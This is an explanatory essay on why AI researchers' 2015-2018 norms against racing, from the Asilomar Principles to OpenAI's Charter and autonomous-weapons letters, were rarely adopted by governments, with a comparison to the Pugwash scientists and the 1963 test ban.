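# Why AI researchers' norms against racing did not bind governments, 2015 to 2018

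## What did AI researchers ask for, and whom did they ask?

Between 2015 and 2018, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers published a series of open letters, principles and pledges on how the world should develop and use AI. Several included a race-avoidance norm, a stated rule that developers or states should not compete in ways that sacrifice safety or start an arms race. The reasoning is that competition can push each side into something neither wants. A company that expects a rival to finish first has a reason to skip safety tests, and an army that expects an enemy to field a new weapon has a reason to field its own. Governments later adopted some of the texts' general ethical principles but almost none of their restraints on racing.

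Six texts matter most for this history. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on extreme risks from powerful technology, organised or hosted five of them. OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory, wrote the other about its own conduct.

### The two letters of 2015

The earliest of the six, the Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 11 January 2015 and does not mention racing. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter names no author and refers questions to Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the institute's president. Tegmark wrote the accompanying list of research topics with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist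 who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. People who had attended a conference on the future of AI that year contributed to the draft.

Just over 70 people had signed the letter at launch, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind and the president of the field's main professional association. On 6 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute's page showed 11,251 signatures. In effect the letter addressed other researchers and their funders. It contained no request to any government.

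Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) went further than the letter in their list of topics, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and whether states could enforce such a ban in practice. Their criteria for judging any AI policy included whether it could be enforced and whether compliance could be verified. They posed all of this as questions for study, but it means that some of the people behind the later appeals had seen the problem of enforcement at the outset.

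Six months later, Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, made a much more specific request. On 28 July 2015, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires, they announced an open letter on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. GBH (2015) reported that the letter was Russell's idea and that he helped draft it. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that the Future of Life Institute had helped organise it.

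The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued that engineers could deploy autonomous weapons within years, and that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if one major military power pushed ahead. Because the weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare or costly raw materials, it said, every large army could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would sooner or later buy them on the black market. The signatories concluded that a military AI race was a bad idea and should be prevented by a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond ...". They noted that chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. They also admitted to a professional interest, because AI weapons might provoke a public backlash against the whole field.

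The definition excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because humans choose their targets, but the signatories did not say what made a weapon "offensive" or how much human control counted as meaningful. Russell and colleagues had listed the question of meaningful control as an unsolved research question months earlier. The letter also did not name an addressee. Only states can ban a weapon, however, and the press release, Robohub's *World’s leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), gave the aim as urging the United Nations to support a ban.

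More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the time of the announcement. The Future of Life Institute's page showed 34,378 signatures on 25 May 2026, but most of the signatories are not researchers. In an earlier count, which the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduced, 2,981 of the 20,171 signatures, or about 15 per cent, came from AI and robotics researchers.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

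In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where the participants agreed 23 principles for AI. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting process. The organisers compiled a long list of views from existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, looked for overlaps and distilled the list into draft principles. They then surveyed the people due to attend and revised the draft heavily in response. At the conference, small breakout groups went through the principles, added new ones and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on each version, and kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent supported it.

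The organisers described the participants as leaders from academia and industry. The 90 per cent threshold shows broad agreement among them, but it probably also favoured general wording, since more people would object to a specific demand. People could also support a principle with reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle against assuming limits on future AI, but told the institute that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close.

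Two of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deal directly with racing. Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Principle 18, "AI Arms Race", reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."

Principle 5 is narrower than its title. Two teams could follow it fully and still compete as hard as they liked to build the more capable system, provided that they kept to the same safety standards. It applies to developers, so it covers a government only if that government runs its own development team. Principle 18 is about states, since an arms race needs rival militaries, but it doesn't specify what they should do, whereas the July 2015 letter had called for a ban. Walsh, who signed the principles, told the Future of Life Institute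 that militaries were already in such an arms race.

Principle 23 addresses racing less directly. It would allow superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to be developed only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". A government that followed it could not pursue superintelligence for national advantage, but the principle restricts only the purpose of the work and sets no limit on its speed. In Principle 3, the drafters asked for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers, the closest they came to saying how their ideas should reach governments.

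The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) that more than 1,500 people had signed by the end of January 2017. The Future of Life Institute's page showed 5,720 signatures on 5 April 2026.

### An appeal to states and two promises

The August 2017 letter is the only one of the six that names states as its addressees. Walsh, one of its key organisers, released it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Melbourne. It went to the member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which discuss autonomous weapons under that treaty and decide by consensus. In December 2016 those states had agreed to begin formal talks, and 19 of them had already called for a ban. The talks were due to open on 21 August 2017, but the UN cancelled the first meeting because a few states had not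 paid their contributions.

The signatories were founders of AI and robotics companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a press release from Walsh's university, puts their number at 116, from 26 countries, and describes the letter as the first joint position by companies in the field. The page with the letter shows 110 signatures. Founders of firms in China and Russia signed alongside Elon Musk and the heads of DeepMind, so the appeal had some support inside rival powers, although these founders did not speak for their countries' defence ministries.

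In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders offered technical advice and asked the member states to "work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race in these weapons". They did not ask for a ban, although the press release did, and Fortune (2017) noted at the time that the letter was more cautious than its publicity. A diplomat who read only the letter could have agreed with all of it and still continued discussions indefinitely.

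In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of how it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote the Charter itself, after feedback from people inside and outside the organization, and did not collect signatures. It said it was worried about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

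This is the most specific race-avoidance norm in the six texts, and the only one that would require somebody to give up a race. It also left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and close enough to success. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, so it was promising to run at the front and to stop when it judged that a rival met those conditions.

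The Charter's clause on competing bound only OpenAI. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, attached the Charter to his evidence to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, described it as a document that "commits our own organization". He urged officials to help define norms and to adopt them in their own work, and he hoped that conventions among researchers would become "templates for law", but he did not ask Congress to apply the clause on competing to the United States.

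The last of the six was a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which the Future of Life Institute organised with Walsh and Tegmark announced in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. The Future of Life Institute (2018) reported that day that over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed, including DeepMind and a British member of parliament, Alex Sobel. They called on governments to create strong international norms, regulations and laws against these weapons. They said these were currently absent, so they would "neither participate in nor support" the weapons' development, manufacture, trade or use (Fortune, 2018). They also invited policymakers to join them. The pledge was partly a substitute for the law that its signatories wanted, and in September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to start negotiating a treaty.

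Every specific request to states in these texts concerned weapons. When the researchers wrote about a race to build advanced AI in general, they gave instructions to development teams or, in OpenAI's case, to themselves. They did not explicitly ask any government not to compete for the lead in civilian AI, though principle 23 implied it.

### Adopting a norm and complying with it

Uptake is how far a state takes over a norm, and it has five steps. Suppose that researchers propose an invented rule: no laboratory should release a new AI system until an outside team has tested it, even if a rival is about to release first. A state could take up the rule in these ways:

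1. It cites the rule. A minister mentions it in a speech without taking a position.
2. It endorses the rule. The government or parliament declares that the rule is right.
3. It makes the rule national policy. The government instructs its own agencies and laboratories to wait for the tests.
4. It commits to the rule with other states. Several governments sign a declaration in which each promises to follow it.
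5. It becomes legally bound. The state ratifies a treaty, and releasing an untested system is now a breach of law.

A state need not take these steps in order and can stop at any of them. For example, California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in August 2018, but the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that the principles created no enforceable policy.

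Compliance means behaving as the norm requires, whether or not one has adopted it. A state that has never heard of the testing rule complies with it if its laboratories always wait for outside tests because their customers insist. A state that ratifies the treaty but secretly lets its military laboratory skip the tests has fully adopted the rule, yet does not comply. A signed declaration therefore shows uptake but not compliance. Similarly, a state that has built no autonomous weapons may be respecting a norm, or it may lack the engineers to build them.

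The distinction applies to companies as well. OpenAI adopted its rule on assisting a rival in 2018, but outsiders could not test its compliance until a rival met the rule's condition. A company can also drop a rule before it is tested. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves the rule out of OpenAI's new principles. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote instead that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) highlighted the rule's removal.

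Four explanations could account for why so few governments adopted the norms against racing, and more than one may be true. One is that governments took no part in writing the norms and so had no stake in them. Another is that the issue got too little attention from the public or officials for any politician to gain by acting on it. A third is that there was no penalty for breaking an agreement and no way for one party to check that another was keeping it. The last is that governments understood the request and judged that competing would better serve their security, wealth or standing.

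## What did governments take up, and what did they leave out?

The clearest official endorsement of the Asilomar AI Principles came from California in 2018. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the Assembly, the state's lower house, introduced resolution ACR 215 on 5 April. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces all 23 principles, including the two on racing and the one on superintelligence. The Legislature "expresses its support" for them as "guiding values for the development of artificial intelligence and of related public policy". Its only order was for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies of the resolution to Kiley.

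An Assembly committee approved the resolution by 10 votes to 0 in June, a Senate committee by 5 to 0 in August and the full Senate by 39 to 0 on 30 August, according to *CA ACR215* (2018) on LegiScan, a legislative tracker. LegiScan lists no roll call for the full Assembly's adoption on 25 June. The resolution had 73 sponsors from both parties.

ACR 215 binds nobody because a resolution adopted in California lacks the force of law and never goes to the governor, as Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature* explains. Kiley used a concurrent resolution, a type that usually deals with the Legislature's internal business, according to the California Legislative Counsel's *Glossary*. When legislators want to give an opinion on a federal matter, they can instead pass a joint resolution and forward it to Congress. Weapons policy is a federal matter, so the Legislature had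 no power over Principle 18, on an arms race in autonomous weapons, and its concurrent resolution was not sent to anyone who had that power.

Kiley does not seem to have wanted more than this. In *Kiley*, an interview with Nick-Kearney for the news service Techwire, he said he was using the resolution to begin a dialogue and "to put some of these issues on people's radar". When it passed, he told the Future of Life Institute that it would help "to reinforce California's competitive edge" in AI. Jessica Cussins, who led the institute's AI policy work, drew a different lesson from the vote and called for new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". Both could welcome the resolution because it did not require California to compete less.

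ACR 215 is an endorsement, one of the five steps of uptake. It came from a single state legislature, California's, and neither the state nor the federal government took further action because of it.

### Did California endorse the principles twice?

In June 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced an almost identical resolution, ACR 96. The California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) shows that the Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023 and that the Senate sent it to its judiciary committee nine days later. It shows no further action and lists the resolution as "Failed". Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) also shows no vote in the Senate. However, AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024.

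California never adopted ACR 96, because a concurrent resolution must pass both houses and this one did not. AGORA's date of enactment is probably a clerical error. It seems to be the end of the two-year legislative session, which, according to the California Legislative Counsel, falls at midnight on 30 November of each even-numbered year.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *ACR 96* (2023), reprinted all 23 principles but described them as covering "research ethics, transparency, and accountability". Hoover's statement mentioned "safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability". Neither description includes racing, and Hoover's includes fairness, although none of the principles is about fairness. No organisation registered support or opposition. The Assembly endorsed the principles on racing in 2023 as part of the full list, and there is little sign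 that anyone there had considered them separately.

Another joint resolution from the same session of the California Legislature, *AJR 6* (2023), would have urged the federal government to halt, for at least six months, the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Its preamble cited the Asilomar AI Principles and described laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". The Assembly referred it to a committee a week after its introduction, and no vote followed.

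The other resolution, SCR 17, concerned general ethics. It supported the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which has five principles on safe systems, discrimination, privacy, explanation and human alternatives to automated decisions. The Senate passed it by 33 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SCR 17* (2023), and the Legislature adopted it in August 2023. The California Legislature's *SCR 17* (2023) went a little further than ACR 215 because it committed legislators to "examining and implementing those principles" in their own laws and policies.

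In one session, the general principles passed both houses, the list that included racing passed one, and the direct request to stop racing got no vote. This is what we would expect if legislators readily accepted general ethics but avoided endorsing restraint. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only three resolutions, ACR 96 stalled without any registered opponent, and a national moratorium is a much larger request than support for a list of values.

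### What a British committee proposed and the government answered

In Britain, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took up the worry about racing directly. Its report *AI in the UK*, published on 16 April 2018, recorded a warning from researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge about an "AI arms race" in which countries sought more sophisticated AI and disregarded safety and ethics. By "arms race" the researchers meant competition over AI in general, so their warning is closer to Principle 5 than to Principle 18.

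The committee agreed with them. It wrote that Britain should lead in steering AI "in a more co-operative direction", and that this was in Britain's own interest. It also recommended that the government hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019, where governments, companies, academics and civil society would develop a common ethical framework.

The committee did not put any of this into its proposed code, however. It suggested five principles:

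1. AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
2. It should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use it to diminish people's data rights or privacy.
4. All citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside it.
5. AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The first of these resembles Principle 23 but omits its references to superintelligence and to the advantage of a single state or organisation. Read literally, the committee's fifth principle goes further than Principle 18 because it would rule out lethal autonomous weapons altogether, but it doesn't mention competition between states.

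It is unclear how much the Asilomar AI Principles influenced the committee. Its survey of existing ethical initiatives included those of IBM, DeepMind, the engineers' association IEEE and several others, but not the Future of Life Institute's. The committee thought talk of superintelligence was out of proportion, and that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The code would not be statutory, at least at first.

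The UK Government did not have to follow the Lords committee's recommendations. Its reply in June, *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), agreed with the committee that a general AI law would be inappropriate. It neither accepted nor refused the proposed summit. It responded to that proposal by saying that the government was taking steps to ensure that the UK was "a global leader on artificial intelligence", and by describing a package of up to £0.95 billion to support the industry. That answer did not mention racing or a more cooperative direction. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, almost four years after the committee's deadline.

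The committee had also complained that the British definition of an autonomous military system differed from other countries'. It required a system to be capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction", and the committee argued that this made it harder to agree on an international definition. The Ministry of Defence replied that it had no plans to change the definition.

The government did not adopt the five principles. It wrote that many of the themes in the debate were "not inherently new or unique", and left the ethical work to a new advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The committee had endorsed the aim of avoiding a race, but the government's response to the committee did not even cite the norm, which is the first step of uptake.

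### How the principles changed on the way to the OECD

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, cited the Asilomar AI Principles in its March 2018 *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems*. It described them as the result of one of the leading initiatives for responsible AI. It then proposed nine principles of its own, based on European treaties and rights: dignity, autonomy, responsibility, justice, democracy, the rule of law, safety, privacy and sustainability.

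Some of the content is very close to the researchers' list. Under autonomy, the group wanted people to be able to choose whether and how to delegate decisions to machines, which is almost exactly Principle 16. It also argued for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. It worried that uncoordinated regulation would lead developers to move to countries with lower ethical standards, which is one way competition can weaken safety. Yet its nine principles contain no request that developers or states avoid racing.

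Later in 2018 AI4People, a group of academics chaired by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, tried to combine the competing lists. *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) reduces 47 principles from six documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the European group's statement and the Lords committee's five principles, to five: beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Explicability here means that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it.

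The synthesis mentioned the arms race under non-maleficence, as a danger about which the Asilomar drafters had been especially explicit. A synthesis of this kind keeps what the lists of principles have in common, so a demand that appears mainly in one list becomes an example under a broader heading. A government could then adopt the five headings and omit the example without rejecting anything. The demand to avoid a race may therefore have dropped out partly because of how experts merged the lists, before any government had to decide whether to accept it.

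Governments themselves adopted the next text, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's 36 members and six other countries signed up to it on 22 May 2019. It contains five principles for AI: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

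The recommendation does not cite the Asilomar AI Principles. It asks governments to cooperate on promoting the OECD's principles and on technical standards, whereas Principle 5 concerned cooperation on safety. Governments also agreed to invest in AI research and to create conditions in which AI could move quickly from the laboratory to the market. This is advice for countries that intend to compete, although they can follow it without sacrificing safety.

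### What survived in the official texts

The table compares the main demands in the Asilomar AI Principles with the principles in four official texts. It omits the British government's reply because that reply proposed no list of principles.

| Demand | California Legislature, ACR 215 (2018) | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2018) | European Group on Ethics (2018) | OECD (2019) |
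|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | In part: no autonomous power to hurt or deceive | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes, as intelligibility | Yes, under autonomy | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes, as designers' responsibility | Not a principle, but it wanted outside oversight of the code | Yes | Yes |
| Shared benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes, under justice | Yes, as inclusive growth |
| Race avoidance | Yes | Not a principle, but urged elsewhere in the report | No | No |
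| Avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons | Yes | No, though its fifth principle would exclude the weapons | No, though it wanted human control of them | No |
| Caution about superintelligence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Step of uptake | Endorsement by the legislature of a US state | Proposal by a committee, which the government did not adopt | Advice to the European Commission | Commitment with other states, not legally binding |

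The first four demands appear in nearly every column. The last three appear as principles only in the column for California, which copied the whole list. None of the three bodies that wrote their own principles included one against racing, whether in AI generally or in weapons. The OECD text, which reached the highest step, does not address either kind of racing.

Official texts therefore broadly took up general ethics and left out race avoidance, with two exceptions. California endorsed the norms against racing and the Lords committee argued for one of them, but neither bound a government. The OECD's omission of weapons means little, since it is an economic organisation and does not negotiate arms control. Its omission of Principle 5 matters more, because safety standards in commercial AI are well within its work.

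The table can't show that governments took their general ethics from the researchers. Safety and accountability were already familiar from product and data protection law, which is presumably part of what the UK Government meant when it said such themes were not new. If so, governments mostly recognised their own principles in the researchers' ethics rather than adopting new ones. Race avoidance was one of the few items that would have required them to do something different.

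A wider sample shows a similar pattern. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents from public bodies, companies and other organisations into eleven themes, none of which is race avoidance. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each. The researchers were willing to keep a rare theme, since solidarity appeared in only six documents, the fewest of any. But they may have counted warnings about an arms race under non-maleficence, so we can't tell from the study how many documents contained one.

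In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane and colleagues (2021) examined what role the state was given in 49 AI policy documents from governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks. They found that the documents gave the state the job of both promoting AI and protecting the public from its risks. A government can do both while requiring transparency or safety. It is much harder to promote a national AI industry while asking it not to try to get ahead, which may be why so few official texts contain such a request. Ulnicane and colleagues did not test this inference.

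### Is "failure" the right word?

One can reasonably argue that the norms did not fail, because, except on weapons, the researchers addressed their rules on racing to developers. It makes little sense to judge a code meant to guide a profession, such as a code of medical ethics, by whether parliaments enact it or treaties include it. The Asilomar AI Principles had thousands of signatories, and within two years the European Group on Ethics and AI4People both treated them as a standard reference.

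This is partly right about Principle 5, but it does not cover the demands about autonomous weapons. Only states can meet those, so the relevant test is what states did. Even Principle 5 depends partly on governments, because a company that slows down for safety may lose to a foreign rival whose government encourages it to hurry.

A different defence is that it is too early to judge. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), two political scientists, argued in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that successful norms go through a life cycle of three stages:

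1. **Emergence.** Committed individuals or groups, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade states that some behaviour is wrong.
2. **Cascade.** Once enough states have accepted the norm, others follow, often because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, though it also matters which ones.
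3. **Internalisation.** The norm becomes so ordinary that people follow it without debate.

Women's suffrage, one of Finnemore and Sikkink's main examples, took many decades to spread. On this view, the AI researchers of 2015 to 2018 were norm entrepreneurs at the first stage, and it would have been surprising if governments had complied within three years. The norm on autonomous weapons has since gained support. At the end of 2016, 19 states supported a ban, about a tenth of the UN's members. Campaigners now count more than 120 in favour of a treaty, well past a third. But Finnemore and Sikkink also stressed the importance of critical states, without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose. The United States and Russia, which would have to be part of any agreement to prevent an arms race, have opposed a binding treaty.

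The life cycle explains less about race avoidance in AI generally. The general principles and the principles on racing appeared in the same list on the same day, with the same signatories. Within two and a half years, 42 governments had committed to principles much like the general ones, while the principles on racing had the endorsement of a single American state legislature. A slow life cycle should have delayed both. More demanding norms may plausibly take longer, but that would explain the difference by how much the norms demand rather than by how much time has passed. Finnemore and Sikkink accepted that many norms never reach the tipping point, so we can't use their model to determine in advance whether a norm is slow or has stalled.

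In 2024 the European Union wrote duties on safety, transparency and human oversight into its AI Act, which turned versions of the general principles into law. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. In May 2024 the OECD's governments revised their recommendation, which by then had 47 adherents, including the European Union. They added that people should be able to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and they addressed the spread of misinformation. They did not add a principle against racing, and the recommendation remained non-binding.

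## How did the Pugwash scientists reach governments, and how much did they change?

Other scientists had asked rival states to stop racing before AI researchers did. From 1957, physicists and other scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Participants and several historians credit these meetings with helping to produce two arms-control treaties, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In both treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union legally bound themselves to some restraint, which is the highest of the five steps of uptake. No state has gone that far with the AI researchers' norms against racing.

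### From a manifesto to a conference

On 9 July 1955 the British philosopher and mathematician Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. They warned that the hydrogen bomb, a new and far more powerful nuclear weapon, had put humanity's future in doubt. Most of the signatories were physicists, nine had won Nobel prizes, and one, Leopold Infeld of Poland, worked in the Soviet bloc.

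According to Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020), the signatories of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked governments to settle their disputes by peaceful means and asked scientists to "assemble in conference" to discuss the danger. The signatories could organize the conference themselves, but governments could ignore the request to settle disputes peacefully.

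Russell and several physicists planned to meet in New Delhi in December 1956, but the Suez crisis forced them to cancel. They then accepted an offer that Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel and railway magnate, had first made in 1955. He would pay for the conference and host it at his property in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there in July 1957, including four from the Soviet Union.

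Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity at the time to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) lists three aims that the participants agreed on: to get governments to listen to them, to keep scientists in different countries in contact, and to make the public understand the danger. Their closing statement called for an end to the arms race and a suspension of bomb tests. This was a norm against racing to build nuclear weapons, and at that stage it had no more official standing than an open letter.

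### How the conferences worked

In December 1957 the organisers set up a Continuing Committee made up of Russell, two British physicists, an American biophysicist and a Soviet physicist. The committee decided who could attend the conferences, often on the recommendation of past participants. Nobody could apply for a place, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another.

The scientists attended as individuals and did not formally represent their governments. They read each other's papers in advance, then discussed them for three to five days under Chatham House rules, which barred them from reporting who had said what. The committee reserved small rooms for unplanned private meetings and arranged banquets, picnics and concerts so that people from opposing blocs would talk informally. From 1961, working groups examined particular problems in more detail. After returning home, participants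 discreetly passed on what they had learned to officials they knew.

The AI researchers made their appeals in almost the opposite way. The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons has more than 34,000 signatures, and its organisers gained publicity from the long list of names. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one Pugwash conference. The Pugwash committee wanted a small group whose members trusted each other and had access to people in power.

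The scientists' access to governments was very uneven. Communist governments chose their own delegates, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Soviet participants were therefore less free to speak, but they had direct access to the Kremlin. Western participants could criticise their governments openly, which was partly why those governments distrusted them. Kraft and Sachse argue that the organisation depended on this imbalance, because it gave Western scientists a possible route to Soviet leaders.

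Western officials began to see a use for the conferences after the 1960 meeting in Moscow. Scientific and policy advisers close to their governments started to attend, including Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner from the United States and Solly Zuckerman from Britain. But Washington was still wary, and in the early 1960s the State Department forbade some of the government's own arms-control advisers to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*).

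Pugwash is a standard example of Track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between well-placed people from rival states who can carry ideas back to their governments. Participants cannot commit their governments, so they can discuss a concession without making it. It also means their ideas have an effect only if officials act on them.

Some scholars also treat Pugwash as an epistemic community, a network of experts with shared knowledge and policy aims whose advice can shape how governments see a problem. This concept helps explain why a government might accept an idea that reached it from another capital through Track II diplomacy, because officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem rely on experts to tell them what the problem is. In 1992 the political scientist Emanuel Adler combined the two concepts by describing Pugwash as a kind of "switchboard" for connections between experts.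 Kraft and Sachse think the term epistemic community fits Pugwash only in part, and they also point out that participants never stopped taking their own bloc's side, especially during a crisis.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

Alarm about nuclear tests was widespread before the first Pugwash conference. In the Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. Roughly half the radioactivity went into the stratosphere and came down around the world over several years. *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) traces a global movement against testing to this explosion.

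Scientists gave the movement much of its evidence. Joseph Rotblat, who signed the manifesto and later ran Pugwash as its secretary general, calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity from its tests. Press coverage of his work made the public angrier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. A survey of children's baby teeth in St Louis drew attention to radioactive strontium-90, which the explosions produced and which collects in teeth and bones.

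In 1957 Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had also signed the manifesto, started a petition for a complete ban on nuclear tests. About 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks. In January 1958 he presented it to the United Nations with more than 9,000 signatures from many countries. The petition resembles the AI researchers' open letters more than any of the nuclear scientists' other efforts does, because it was public, gathered as many names as possible and went to the UN.

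Governments did not do what the petition asked. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused their tests in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. By the end of 1962 the world's tests had released the equivalent of more than 500 million tons of TNT. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty* (2009) notes that the treaty still allowed underground tests if the radioactive debris stayed inside the testing country. France and China did not sign, and China exploded its first bomb the following year.

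Underground tests remained legal because the two superpowers could not agree on how to check for them. Other countries can detect debris from an atmospheric test from far away, but a small underground test shakes the ground much as a minor earthquake does, and it may be impossible to tell the two apart with a distant seismometer. Barth, a historian of science, writes that American and Soviet negotiators failed in 1959 to agree on methods for detecting small underground explosions. The United States had argued since 1946 that an arms-control agreement without adequate controls was worthless.

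The obvious remedy was to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. The United States demanded at least eight such visits a year inside the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders feared what American inspectors might see and would not accept so many. The two sides instead banned only the tests they could detect from outside, which required no inspectors.

Public alarm over fallout best explains what the treaty contained. The treaty banned the tests that scattered radioactivity over other countries and allowed underground tests, which mostly did not, although both kinds help governments develop new weapons. For this reason von Hippel calls it an environmental treaty and not an arms-control one. If the scientists' arguments about the arms race had been decisive, we would expect governments to have restricted underground testing as well.

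Pauling's influence is hard to separate from that of public alarm, because he was both responding to it and adding to it. Any effect he had on governments probably came through voters. He was an outsider in Washington and protested outside the White House in 1962. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, by contrast, had helped to design his country's hydrogen bomb and could appeal in person to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Even so, Khrushchev ignored his request for fewer large tests.

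Pugwash has some claim to credit for the test ban, though a weaker one than the fallout movement. Its participants had asked for a suspension of tests in 1957, and its meetings let scientists from both blocs compare what they knew about radiation. A literature review by the historian Paul Rubinson, summarised by Karnofsky (2019) in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, cites people closely involved in the negotiations who gave the conferences direct credit.

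In other work, Rubinson has shown that officials in Washington were suspicious of American Pugwash scientists, and that fear of communism made it hard for the scientists to raise money. They could still have supplied useful arguments, but they seem unlikely to have won over the Kennedy administration. The superpowers also had other unofficial channels, including the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 until the treaty was signed. Pugwash probably made agreement somewhat easier, but the treaty could well have happened without it.

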